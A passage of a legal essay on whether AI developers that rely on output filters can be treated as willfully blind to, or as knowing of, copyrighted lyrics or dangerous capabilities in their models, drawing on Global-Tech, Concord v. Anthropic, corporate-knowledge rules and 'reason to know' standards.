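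Kennedy, by now on the Supreme Court, was the only dissenter. "Willful blindness is not knowledge", he wrote, and judges shouldn't stretch a statute by analogy. He argued that a person can think it highly probable that a product infringes and still conclude that it doesn't. He also thought the doctrine unnecessary, because jurors can often infer actual knowledge from the same facts. English law is closer to his view. *Westminster City Council v Croyalgrange* (1986), which *Knowledge by Any Other Name* calls the leading English authority, allows a court to infer knowledge from evidence that a defendant deliberately shut his eyes to the obvious.

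Kennedy also complained that the Court had decided the matter in a patent case, without hearing from criminal defense lawyers. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) describes the decision as the first in which the Court let willful blindness satisfy a statutory requirement of knowledge, and predicts that the test will apply to federal crimes as well. Courts have also used the doctrine in copyright cases such as *Viacom v. YouTube*, although after *Cox v. Sony* even knowledge may not be enough for secondary copyright liability.

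### Whether chosen ignorance is as bad as knowledge

The usual defense of the doctrine is that people who choose ignorance are as much to blame as people who know, which legal philosophers call the equal culpability thesis. Alex Sarch remarks in an *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019) that courts often invoke the thesis but rarely examine it. The thesis is plausible enough for the courier, who is willing to carry drugs and could check for them in seconds, but leaves the suitcase closed so that he can later deny knowing about them.

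Husak and Callender tried to define what is wrong with the courier's conduct. On their account, a person is willfully ignorant of a fact when he suspects it with good reason, doesn't use quick, reliable and ordinary means of finding out, and wants to stay ignorant so that he has a defense if caught. Someone who fails to check out of laziness or lack of curiosity isn't willfully ignorant. The person also doesn't have to think the fact highly probable. Suppose a stranger pays three tourists to carry one suitcase each and tells them that two are empty. Each tourist should put the chance that he is carrying drugs at no more than one in three, but he still seems willfully ignorant.

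Husak and Callender deny that willful blindness always amounts to knowledge. In their example, Smith and Jones have the same evidence that a gem is a diamond. Jones also knows that only a diamond will scratch a ruby, and he has a ruby at hand but chooses not to do the test. Jones has no more evidence than Smith, so if Smith doesn't know that the gem is a diamond, neither does Jones. A court could still treat Jones as if he knew, but Husak and Callender don't think it should do so just because he is as blameworthy as someone who knows. Similarly, a court can't convict an assassin of murder if he misses, even though he may be as wicked as one who hits.

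They also suspect that many willfully ignorant defendants are less to blame than those who know, because usually only people with small parts in a crime can stay ignorant. A courier can avoid looking in the suitcase, but the person who packed it knows what's inside. An AI developer doesn't fit this pattern. It chose the training data and trained the model, yet it can be truly ignorant of what the weights contain because nobody can simply read them.

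Some people have respectable reasons for not asking. Luban's *Contrived Ignorance* (1999) describes how criminal defense lawyers preserve deniability by rarely asking clients whether they did it and by cutting off those who seem eager to confess. Hellman's *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009) argues that such lawyers can be justified in staying ignorant, as can doctors who trust what patients tell them about their pain. For Hellman, choosing to stay ignorant is culpable only when that choice is unjustified.

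Sarch starts from a duty to investigate. His earlier article, *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014), rejects the equal culpability thesis in its broad form and also criticizes the versions that Husak, Luban and Hellman defend. Webster, in *How to Theorise about the Criminal Law*, summarizes Sarch's alternative as the view that, other things being equal, a willfully ignorant person is as culpable as a knowing one if her failure to inform herself was culpable enough. Such failures vary in how culpable they are, so skipping a five-minute check on something deadly is worse than skipping a month's work on something trivial.

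People often make themselves ignorant well before they do any harm. A developer might, for example, stop keeping records in January and unknowingly help an attacker in June. Smith (1983) calls the earlier step a "benighting act" and asks whether the person is also to blame for the later wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether culpable ignorance is a full excuse, a partial excuse or no excuse. A court that finds willful blindness in effect treats the ignorance as no excuse.

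American courts disagree about whether a defendant's reasons for staying ignorant matter. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Heredia* (2007), border agents found 349 pounds of marijuana in a car Carmen Heredia had borrowed from her aunt. Heredia admitted suspecting drugs but said the suspicion came only after she had passed the last freeway exit before the checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to stop. The court held that prosecutors didn't have to prove she stayed ignorant to give herself a defense. It was enough that she deliberately avoided the truth, though someone who can't safely check hasn't avoided it deliberately. Three other federal appeals courts required proof that the defendant wanted a defense.

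Judge Andrew Kleinfeld agreed with the result in *Heredia* but thought the rule dangerously broad. He feared that it would make FedEx guilty of a felony. FedEx knows that some of its packages very probably contain drugs, but it chooses not to open them because inspection would take time and money and offend customers. The same concern applies to a company that answers millions of chatbot requests.

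### The charge against the developer

The case against a developer that relies on a filter has four steps:

1. The developer believes that the weights very probably retain the capability.
2. It acts deliberately to avoid learning a relevant fact.
3. The filter is that act.
4. A court should therefore treat the developer as knowing the fact.

The developer's belief is the easiest part to prove. Comparing every answer with a database of lyrics is evidence that a company expected some matches. But people also take precautions against unlikely events, and knowing of a risk does not meet the *Global-Tech* standard. A filter that blocks almost all biology questions, as Fable 5's did at launch, is only weak evidence of what the developer believed about any particular pathogen.

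Lyrics raise the problem of the three tourists on a larger scale. Suppose a developer thinks its model has memorized about a third of the 1,000 songs in its training data but doesn't know which. If the chances are independent, the probability that it has memorized none of them is (2/3)^1000, which is practically zero, so the developer can be all but certain that some songs are in the weights. For any one song, though, it puts the probability at one in three, which is not high. Husak and Callender could still call the developer willfully ignorant if it avoided checking in order to have a defense. Under *Global-Tech*, a songwriter would have to show that the developer thought her song had very probably been memorized, which is much easier for a worldwide hit than for an obscure album track.

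If a developer has tried unlearning and honestly believes the model no longer retains the songs, the Ninth Circuit's instruction rules out willful blindness, even if the belief is foolish. Believing that the filter will catch every song isn't enough, because that belief doesn't concern what the model retains.

### Which fact the developer avoids

It is much harder to show that using the filter was a way to avoid knowledge, and whether it was depends on what the developer allegedly avoided learning.

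| Fact | How the developer could learn it | Effect of the filter on what it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | Test the model with the filter off | None |
| The model has memorized a particular song | Ask for the song, or calculate its probability from the weights | Can help, because a blocked answer may identify the song |
| Users are getting the model to produce it | Keep and read records of requests and answers | Helps, if the developer records what the filter blocks |
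| The filter fails | Check a sample of the answers it let through | None on its own, because a filter can't report what it missed |

The filter doesn't stop the developer from learning any of these facts, because the developer still has the weights and can run the model without it. For songs and books, this is easy enough to fit Husak and Callender's description of quick, reliable and ordinary means. Finding out how much a model could help with a biological weapon takes experts and much more work, so a developer that hasn't done it is less obviously avoiding the answer.

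A filter can even produce evidence of memorization. Google's filter often named the book it had blocked, and a developer that saves such messages is compiling a list of works its model has probably memorized. The list isn't conclusive, since a user may have pasted the text into the request, but a company trying not to know what its model had memorized would be unlikely to compile one.

Knowledge of what particular users do is harder to prove. Kleinfeld's FedEx example was hypothetical, but in 2014 prosecutors charged FedEx over shipments for illegal online pharmacies. According to Just Security, they alleged that officials had warned the company several times, which is more warning than it had in Kleinfeld's example. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge reportedly doubted that they could prove FedEx knew about the illegal drugs.

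### Why a filter usually isn't blindness

Defenders of filters reply that a developer who installs one is responding to a known risk, not avoiding knowledge of it. A homeowner who suspects faulty wiring and installs a circuit breaker may be careless if she doesn't call an electrician, but the breaker doesn't stop her from finding out whether the wiring is faulty.

This reply works for most filters, and it also shows a weakness in the charge of willful blindness. More evidence that a developer found the capability before building the filter brings the case closer to actual knowledge, which the Ninth Circuit called inconsistent with willful blindness. Prosecutors can offer jurors both theories as alternatives, but jurors consider willful blindness only if they reject actual knowledge.

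Critics can answer that a filter reduces the information that reaches the developer, because without one, users would post the lyrics they obtained and publishers would complain. That is true, but willful blindness requires a deliberate step to avoid learning, and the loss of most of those complaints is a side effect of the filter. The argument would succeed against a company whose managers wanted the filter because it would stop complaints before anyone had to investigate them. A plaintiff would need evidence of that purpose beyond the filter itself.

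A developer might also treat its filter as a reason not to test the model. It is unclear whether failing to look is enough for willful blindness. The Supreme Court required active efforts to avoid knowing, but one of the decisions it cited for its test involved a defendant who "intentionally failed to investigate". Jewell did no more than leave a compartment closed. The safest reading is that an omission counts if the defendant chose it to avoid finding out, so the developer's reasons for not testing matter more than the filter.

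### Five developers

Five hypothetical developers offer the same hosted model with the same lyrics filter. All of them suspect from the start that the model has memorized a certain famous song.

Suppose a developer tests its model with the output filter off, finds that the model can reproduce a song, and logs every request the filter blocks. This developer isn't willfully blind, because it investigated. It knows that the song is in the weights and that people ask for it. It may not know how often the filter fails, since its log contains only what the filter caught, but it hasn't tried to avoid finding out.

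Another developer tests only the filtered product. This is a sensible way to learn what customers will see, but it reveals little about what the weights contain. If nobody at the company thought of turning the filter off, it was careless at most. If engineers asked to run the unfiltered test and a manager refused because of what it might find, the company looks a lot like Pentalpha. Most likely, the team had two weeks before launch and spent them on the product. Jurors who followed the Ninth Circuit's instruction would have to treat that as carelessness unless they found that somebody had chosen not to know.

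The developer that turns off logging for privacy is the hardest of the five cases. It can't learn who asks for the song or how often. Husak and Callender wouldn't call it willfully ignorant, because it isn't trying to prepare a defense. Hellman's approach would probably excuse it too, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages and reasonably want no record. The Ninth Circuit is stricter. Kleinfeld quotes the *Heredia* majority as holding that an innocent motive for deliberate ignorance doesn't prevent a conviction, so the developer would have to argue that its ignorance was only a by-product of protecting users. On Sarch's view, much would depend on what it could reasonably have done instead. For instance, it could count the blocked requests for each song without recording who made them. A developer that rejected even an anonymous count would struggle to justify that choice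 on privacy grounds.

Now suppose that a developer turns off the same logs because its lawyers have advised that the records would give it knowledge. This time the company wants to be able to deny knowing, which is the motive that Kleinfeld, Husak and Callender require, and it has no evident justification of the kind Hellman would accept. This is the strongest of the five cases for willful blindness, although a plaintiff may have trouble proving it because a company's conversations with its lawyers are usually confidential even in court. The filter is irrelevant, since an order to stop logging for this reason would be just as suspicious at a company without one.

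Even here, the court can treat the developer as knowing only the fact it avoided learning, and only if it thought that fact highly probable. The charge of willful blindness fits a developer that believed users were regularly getting the song past the filter, but not one that believed the filter worked, since that developer would have expected the logs to show a long series of failed attempts.

The last developer forbids its staff to study memorization. It has the weights and the test takes little effort, yet it has not only failed to look but also ordered other people not to. Without some other explanation, the ban is strong evidence of willful blindness about the famous song, and weaker evidence for songs the developer had no particular reason to suspect. In biology there could be a better explanation, because a study of what an unfiltered model can do might itself produce dangerous instructions.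 That is a good reason to restrict the work to a few trusted people, but a complete ban would leave nobody at the company able to say what the filter has to stop.

At Pentalpha, Sham both understood the patent markings and decided what to tell the lawyer, but at a large AI company, an engineer may suspect memorization while an executive who has never heard of it cancels the research to save money. Just Security notes that an American corporation can be criminally liable for what employees do within the scope of their jobs and partly for its benefit. But that doesn't mean a court may combine one employee's suspicion with another's order and call the result willful blindness.

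### Blinding oneself and hiding facts from others

Many complaints about filters are really about concealment. A lyrics filter hides the song from the songwriter, but the developer can turn the filter off and look. People who conceal a fact usually know it, so evidence of concealment tends to prove actual knowledge instead of willful blindness, in which a person has avoided learning the fact.

The same defendant can hide one thing and avoid learning another. Pentalpha hid the copying from its lawyer, which kept Pentalpha from learning about the patent. The Supreme Court also cites bankruptcy cases from 1930 and 1940 about the crime of knowingly concealing a bankrupt debtor's property. The courts in those cases held that the crime covered people who hid the property while closing their eyes to obvious signs that a receiver or trustee was in charge of it.

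An AI developer could repeat Pentalpha's method by hiring outside evaluators, giving them only the filtered product and publishing their favorable report. If the developer has already found the songs in its own tests, it is concealing them from the evaluators and the public. If it only suspects they are there and wants a clean report to rely on, it is also blinding itself. The developer could remove most of the objection by telling the evaluators that they are testing the filtered product, since they could then say what their report doesn't cover.

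Just Security lists suppressing internal warnings among the things that could expose a developer to criminal liability. Timing matters here too, because a manager who tells staff to stop sending test results is avoiding knowledge, while one who deletes the results after reading them already has the knowledge and is hiding it.

Prosecutors alleged that staff at Backpage, a website for classified advertisements, removed explicit offers of sex for money from advertisements and then published the edited versions, which hid what was for sale and let the sale go ahead. This resembles an output filter only superficially, because an ordinary lyrics filter tries to stop the lyrics from being delivered. The equivalent of the alleged editing would be a filter that changed a few words of each song so that publishers' searches wouldn't find it, and then delivered the rest.

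A songwriter makes her case harder if she accuses a developer of willful blindness when it has concealed what it found. She would have to prove that it avoided finding out, and its test reports would show that it did find out. The same reports would help her prove actual knowledge. To prove that, the music publishers in *Concord v. Anthropic* also rely on the guardrails themselves. She can request the reports in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. A developer that blinded itself will have no such reports, so she will need the emails and meeting notes that explain why nobody ran the tests.

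## Actual knowledge: when a filter shows what its developer knew

A songwriter trying to prove that a developer knew about her song would normally look for a test report or an incriminating email. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, eight music publishers argued that Anthropic's filter was also evidence of what the company knew, because a company that detects and blocks requests for lyrics learns that people are making them. In October 2025 a federal judge found the argument plausible enough to let their claim go ahead. The publishers dropped the claim six months later, so the court never decided whether their allegations were true.

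### Concord v. Anthropic

The publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023, listing 500 songs. They alleged that Anthropic had trained its model Claude on their lyrics and that Claude reproduced them on request. They accused Anthropic of direct infringement, and of contributory and vicarious infringement for what Claude's users did.

The publishers also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would bind Anthropic during the case. The two sides settled part of that request in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), which Judge Eumi Lee signed on January 2, 2025. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails, apply similar ones to new models, and make no change that would materially weaken them. If the publishers thought the guardrails were failing, they could notify Anthropic in writing. Anthropic then had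 to investigate and reply in detail, either explaining when and how it would address the problem or clearly stating that it wouldn't.

Under its terms, the agreement is not an admission of fault, so the publishers couldn't present it as a confession. The notice procedure matters more for showing what Anthropic knew. Once a publisher has written to Anthropic that Claude is still reciting a particular song, Anthropic can hardly deny having heard about it, and any decision to do nothing would also be in writing.

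On March 26, 2025, Judge Lee dismissed both secondary claims but let the publishers try again. Anthropic's *Motion to Dismiss* (2024) had argued that the publishers identified no infringement by a user and didn't allege that Anthropic knew of specific infringing acts. The judge agreed on both points. The complaint contained many examples of lyrics Claude had produced. But Complete Music Update's *Music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic cut down by the judge* (2025) explains that it didn't identify who had typed the prompts. At the hearing, the publishers appeared to acknowledge that they or their investigators had typed some of them, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*. Judge Lee didn't decide whether a copyright owner's own test can count as infringement by a user.

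The publishers' amended complaint, filed that April, relied on the guardrails. It alleged that:

1. Anthropic built guardrails before the lawsuit because it had detected specific cases of Claude producing the publishers' lyrics.
2. To improve the guardrails, it collected users' prompts and Claude's answers, including answers that copied lyrics.
3. Whenever a request for lyrics triggered a guardrail, Anthropic received a notice and became aware of that request.
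4. Anthropic studied how users tried to get around the guardrails, and found cases in which the guardrails had failed.

In August 2025 a judge refused to make Anthropic give the publishers the names of people who had used Claude to get lyrics, as Eslinger (2025) reported in *Music Publishers Denied Anthropic User Info In AI Case*.

The publishers didn't need the names at this stage. On October 6, 2025, Judge Lee of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in her *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* that the four allegations plausibly showed actual knowledge of specific infringement by Claude's users. She therefore didn't consider the publishers' four other arguments about knowledge. She also didn't decide whether reason to know would have been enough, and said the law on that question was unsettled.

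A motion to dismiss tests only whether the complaint would state a valid claim if its factual allegations were true. Anthropic said these allegations were false, and the judge replied that it could contest them later. The order is therefore some authority that a developer's guardrails can help show what it knew. But the judge did not find that Anthropic's guardrails worked as the publishers described, or that Anthropic knew of any infringement.

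The allegations also differ in strength. A guardrail that blocks a request is poor evidence of infringement, because the user got no lyrics. Arguably the model has already made a copy by the time an output filter stops it, but it would be odd to blame the user for lyrics she never received. The allegation that Anthropic studied the guardrails' failures is much stronger because, if it is true, lyrics got through and someone at the company looked at what had happened. The court relied on all four allegations together and didn't say whether any one would have been enough.

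### What happened to the claim

On April 20, 2026, the publishers permanently dropped both secondary claims in Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026). They gave no reason. *On same day Anthropic's summary judgment motion is due* (2026), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits, suggested *Cox v. Sony* as a possible reason. In that case, decided less than four weeks earlier, the Supreme Court required intent for contributory infringement. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (2026), Judge Lee then told the two sides how to withdraw the claims properly. The publishers filed a new complaint without the claims in May, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music v. Anthropic I Second Amended Complaint*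 (2026).

The claim that Anthropic infringed directly is still pending, and Anthropic now cites its guardrails in its own defense. It has asked the judge to decide the case in its favor without a trial. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic argues that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer, that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the disputed outputs, and that it has long used guardrails against reproducing lyrics and later strengthened them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reported that Judge Lee heard arguments on October 21, 2026, without ruling.

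The same publishers have a second lawsuit against Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026), Anthropic objected that this complaint contained no example of an infringing output. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reported that in early November the judge dismissed claims in that case too, again with permission to amend.

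The October 2025 order has limited weight as precedent because it is one trial judge's ruling on a claim the publishers later abandoned, and because *Cox* has since changed the law of contributory infringement. Its reasoning about evidence could still matter wherever a plaintiff must prove knowledge.

### What each kind of record proves

A developer can know that its model can recite a song, that some users get it to do so, or that a particular user did so on a particular occasion. Proving one doesn't prove the others. The table shows what four common records can establish.

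| Record | The model has the capability | Some users misuse it | This user did so on this occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist (the texts or terms a filter looks for) | Weak evidence, unless someone added the entry after seeing the model produce it | Weak evidence | No |
| Classifier log (what the filter flagged, and when) | Only if it includes the model's answers | Shows attempts, and successes if it covers answers that got through | Yes, if it identifies the account and the answer, and the answer got through |
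| Red-team report (results from testers hired to attack the model) | Strong evidence for the version tested | No | No |
| System card (the developer's published account of its tests) | Strong evidence, in the developer's own words | Only if it reports on real use | No |

The value of a blocklist entry as evidence depends heavily on how the song got onto the list. If a publisher supplied its whole catalogue and an engineer loaded all of it, the list shows that the developer wanted to be careful with that publisher's songs, but it is almost no evidence of which ones the model has memorized. If an engineer added one song the morning after a customer got Claude or a similar model to recite it, the entry and the message explaining it are good evidence that the model could recite the song and that it did so for the customer.

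Many entries in a classifier's logs can be false alarms, which limits their value as evidence against individual users. Suppose a hosted model handles a million conversations a day, and 100 of them are real attempts to get help with a weapon. A classifier that catches 95% of those attempts, and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless conversations, will flag about 1,095 conversations. Only 95 of them, fewer than one in eleven, are real attempts. A developer that sees only a flag doesn't know that the user is dangerous, and shouldn't even think it probable. It may well know once an employee has read the conversation.

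A filter that compares answers with a database of lyrics makes fewer mistakes of this kind, because it looks for particular words in a particular order. But even an accurate match doesn't show whether the user has a license or is a critic quoting a chorus for a review, so it doesn't always give the developer knowledge of infringement.

Red-team reports have the same weakness as the publishers' first complaint. The red-teamers who extracted the lyrics worked for the company, so their success is not evidence that any customer did the same. A report on last year's model is also weaker evidence about this year's, because the weights are different.

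System cards matter most in the biology example. Anthropic published its finding about Fable 5, so it could hardly deny knowing about the capability, but the finding doesn't identify any customer who is misusing that capability.

How specific the knowledge must be depends on the claim. Under the Ninth Circuit rule that Judge Lee applied, the test is whether the operator of a computer system has "actual knowledge that specific infringing material is available using its system". Courts developed that rule for services such as the file-sharing network Napster and Google's image search, where an infringing file already exists and a notice can include its location. A song in a model's weights has no such location, and the lyrics appear only when somebody asks for them.

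A songwriter could argue that a memorized song counts as "available", so a red-team report naming her song would be enough to show actual knowledge. A developer would answer that nothing infringing is available until a user extracts it, so the songwriter must show that the developer knew of real extractions. Judge Lee didn't have to choose between these readings, because the publishers alleged that Anthropic knew about both the lyrics and the users' requests. The choice could decide a case about a well-filtered model, since the developer may have proof of memorization but no record that any user extracted the song.

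### Whose knowledge counts

A company can know things only through people, so courts need rules about whose knowledge counts. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of case law that judges often follow, gives the general American rule. A company counts as knowing a fact if one of its employees knows it and the fact is material to that employee's duties. An engineer who maintains the lyrics filter and sees it fail gives the company that knowledge even if she tells nobody, but an accountant who hears about the failure at lunch probably doesn't.

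Deciding what a developer knew is harder when several employees each know only some of the facts. A researcher might know that the model has memorized a song, an analyst might know that one account asks for it every night, and a support agent might have a message showing that the filter sometimes lets it through. None of them knows that the account's user has been getting the song, but someone with all three facts would probably infer it.

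American courts disagree about whether to add such facts together. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told jurors that if different employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a case about false claims for government money, another appeals court rejected this way of proving knowledge because it could make a company liable even if no single employee had the knowledge the statute requires.

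The stricter view seems better for claims that require actual knowledge. Large developers have separate teams for training, safeguards and customer support, and the three employees may never have met. Combining what they know would attribute to the company a conclusion that nobody there has reached. But if the company separated the teams to prevent anyone from reaching that conclusion, it could be found willfully blind.

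English courts traditionally looked for a company's knowledge in its "directing mind and will", usually somebody near the top. *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand to judges in London, made the test more flexible. Two of Meridian's investment managers had bought a large stake in another company without telling Meridian's board. The judges attributed the managers' knowledge to Meridian, because companies could otherwise easily evade the duty to disclose such purchases. On this approach, whether a safety engineer's knowledge counts as the developer's depends on the purpose of the rule the developer has allegedly broken.

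Sometimes software records an event but no employee knows about it, because nobody reads the record. The publishers alleged that Anthropic "became aware" of each request that triggered a guardrail. That is a fair description if an employee read the records, but much less convincing if they went into a file that nobody opened. A court that accepted it in the second case would have to say that a hosting company knows everything on its computers.

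In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and Singapore's highest court had to decide whether the seller knew that the buyers were making a mistake. The court examined what the programmer had known and expected, because the software only followed the programmer's instructions. By the same reasoning, an engineer who writes a lyrics filter knows that people will ask for lyrics, but doesn't know who has asked. An unread log of requests is better evidence that the developer had reason to know than that it actually knew.

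### Whether careful developers fare worse

Suppose two developers train similar models on the same lyrics. One tests its model, installs a filter, and reads the logs. The other does none of this because it has never thought about lyrics, so it isn't willfully blind. Both models recite the same song to the same number of people. On a claim that requires actual knowledge, the songwriter has plenty of evidence against the careful developer and almost none against the careless one. If courts reward this ignorance, they will add to the disincentive to investigate that Ramakrishnan describes.

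This worry has a well-known precedent. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York judge held that the online service Prodigy was legally the publisher of its users' messages, in part because it screened them for offensive language. Four years earlier, another court had ruled for its competitor CompuServe, which didn't review what appeared on its service. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, an online intermediary likewise doesn't lose its protection from liability merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content. Neither law clearly helps the developer in the lyrics example. Section 230 doesn't cover copyright claims, and it is uncertain whether a chatbot that writes its own answers is an intermediary.

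American evidence law also offers some protection. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff can't use a precaution the defendant took after an injury to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. If a shopkeeper puts a handrail on the stairs after a customer falls, the customer can't tell jurors that the handrail proves the stairs were unsafe. The official notes to the rule explain that repairs are consistent with a pure accident, and quote an English judge who rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". The notes add that the law shouldn't discourage people from making things safer.

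The rule helps a developer that adds a filter after a songwriter complains, but it has several limits:

- It covers only measures taken after the harm. A filter that was running at launch is outside the rule, and so is one that the developer installed in March if the user got the song in June.
- It allows the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the developer disputes that. A plaintiff might say that proving knowledge is another purpose. The developer could reply that knowledge is what makes its conduct culpable, so the plaintiff is using the filter for the purpose the rule forbids.
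- Many courts apply it to the repair itself but not to the investigation that led to it. The filter might stay out of the trial while the test report and the logs come in.
- It governs evidence, not what a plaintiff may allege in a complaint. The publishers in *Concord* could therefore describe the guardrails in order to get past a motion to dismiss, whatever jurors might later have been allowed to hear.

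Rule 407 addresses only a small part of the objection, because most developers install filters before launch and the logs are usually more damaging evidence than the filter.

Knowledge of infringement hurts a developer mainly when the developer fails to act on it. Under the test Judge Lee applied, a system operator was liable only if it knew about specific infringing material, could "take simple measures to prevent further damage", and went on providing access anyway. A developer that sees a song get through on Monday and blocks it on Tuesday has knowledge, but also a good defense. One whose logs show the same song getting through every week for six months rightly has a serious problem. A careless developer may also soon lose the advantage of not knowing, because a songwriter can send it a letter with examples.

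This answer works less well for failures that are hard to fix. A developer may learn of a jailbreak that gets past its biology filter and have no reliable way to stop it. It must then either restrict the product or keep selling it with a known weakness, while a competitor that never looked for the jailbreak doesn't face that choice. In copyright, the word "simple" means the developer doesn't have to stop every leak by whatever means necessary, but other claims may require more.

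The objection also applies before a plaintiff has proved anything. Judge Lee's order let a claim proceed on allegations that Anthropic denied, and defending such a claim is expensive even if the defendant wins. A small developer might read the order and decide to keep fewer logs. Anthropic says it strengthened its guardrails over time, but this is weak evidence that the risk doesn't deter developers, because the stipulation already required Anthropic to keep its guardrails.

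Courts could meet much of the objection by requiring plaintiffs to show not just that a filter existed, but that someone at the company saw a particular failure and had time to correct it. Of the publishers' four allegations, the one about studying the guardrails' failures comes closest to this standard, although it omits how long Anthropic had to respond and what it did next.

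## Reason to know and the duty to look

Some laws let a plaintiff prove that a company had "reason to know" a fact, or that it "should have known", instead of proving that anyone there actually knew. A developer that has never tested its model may be liable under one of these standards and not the other, even though the two phrases sound interchangeable.

### Two phrases that sound alike

The usual American definitions of "reason to know" and "should know" come from section 12 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs. A person has reason to know a fact if he has information from which a reasonably intelligent person would infer it, or would act as though it were true. A person should know a fact if a reasonable person would have found it out while carrying out a duty to somebody else. "Should know" therefore also covers what an investigation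 would have turned up, but only for someone with a duty to investigate.

The distinction helped decide *John Doe v. City of Los Angeles* (2007), a California Supreme Court case about sexual abuse in an Explorer Scout program. Because so much time had passed, the plaintiffs could sue only if the city "knew or had reason to know, or was otherwise on notice" of the abuse, and the city won. CLM's *Unfair Standard?* (2014), an article for lawyers who defend school districts, explains that under this standard a school principal isn't liable for what she would have discovered by secretly searching a teacher's desk.

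The definition also takes account of any "superior intelligence" the person has. An engineer who trains language models can draw conclusions from a file that a shopkeeper could not, and a court will expect her to draw them.

In the lyrics example, suppose the developer has never tested its model for a certain song. If a publisher has sent it three transcripts of the model reciting the chorus, the developer has reason to know, even if whoever opened the letter drew no conclusion. It probably also has reason to know if its own records show that the lyrics appeared 3,000 times in the training data, because an expert would expect the model to memorize such a text. If the lyrics appeared once and nobody has complained, the developer has no reason to know. It may still be the case that it should have known, since a short test would have shown whether the model could recite the lyrics, but the songwriter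 would first have to show that the developer owed her a duty to run that test.

Neither standard requires that the developer suspected anything or avoided finding out, so both cover careless developers who were not willfully blind.

### Removing copyright notices

Section 1202(b) of the US Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* forbids people to remove "copyright management information" (such as a song's title, its author's name or its copyright notice) without permission. A plaintiff must prove that the defendant removed the information intentionally and knew, or had "reasonable grounds to know", that the removal would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" an infringement. The "reasonable grounds" standard applies only in civil cases, and a prosecutor must prove knowledge.

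A successful plaintiff can choose fixed damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. For the 500 songs in *Concord v. Anthropic*, at one violation each, that would be $1.25 million to $12.5 million. The judge may reduce the award for a defendant that proves it had no reason to believe it was breaking the law.

The *Concord* publishers' first attempt at this claim failed in March 2025 because, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic scores dismissal of secondary liability, DMCA CMI claims of Concord Music* (2025), they hadn't specifically alleged that Anthropic removed anything on purpose. Their new complaint alleged that Anthropic's cofounders had chosen between two programs for extracting text from web pages. According to the complaint, they tried jusText, which left in the footnotes, the copyright owner's name and the notice "© 2019". Newspaper removed all three, which the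 cofounders considered "a significant improvement". The complaint also cited a 2020 research paper to show that some of the cofounders knew models memorize and repeat a lot of their training data.

In her October 2025 order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lee let this claim go ahead too. She inferred from the allegations that Anthropic had a reasonable basis to know that removing the notices would conceal its own infringement. Anthropic had objected that the allegations showed at most that it wanted the notices gone, and not why. It might well have had an innocent reason, since a copyright line at the foot of a web page is of little use in teaching a model prose. But an innocent motive is much less useful as a defense under the lower standard, because a company can remove notices to tidy its data and still have information from which a reasonable person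 would infer that the removal will hide copying.

Plaintiffs can still fail on this point. The National Law Review describes a 2022 appeal in which a hotel photographer lost because he hadn't shown that the defendant knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that its actions would lead to or conceal infringement. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* rejected a claim under section 1202(b)(1) because the judge had already found that Meta's copying was fair use, so there was no infringement to conceal.

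An output filter is no defense against the accusation about Newspaper, because the alleged wrong took place when Anthropic prepared its training data. The filter is more useful against the related claim that Anthropic distributed lyrics knowing that someone had removed the notices, because Anthropic does not distribute lyrics that the filter blocks.

### Exports and dangerous customers

US export regulations use "reason to know" differently. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, they have since 1996 defined knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur, and they list "reason to know" as a variant of "know". An exporter therefore has reason to know only if it is aware of the high probability, whereas under the Restatement it is enough that a reasonable person would have drawn the inference. In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security,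 which administers the controls, proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard, but the change never took effect.

The export definition is still easier to meet than the *Global-Tech* test for willful blindness, which also requires deliberate steps to avoid the truth. Under the export rules, "willful avoidance of facts" is only one kind of evidence that the exporter was aware. If copyright law used this definition, a developer that thought there was a 90% chance its model had memorized a song would count as knowing that it had, even if the developer hadn't avoided any facts, but a developer that put the chance at one in three would not.

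The US Treasury's *Knowledge* (2024), a definition from its rules on certain foreign investments, lists actual knowledge, awareness of a high probability and reason to know as separate possibilities. "Reason to know" therefore has no fixed meaning across American law, and a developer has to check each statute's definition.

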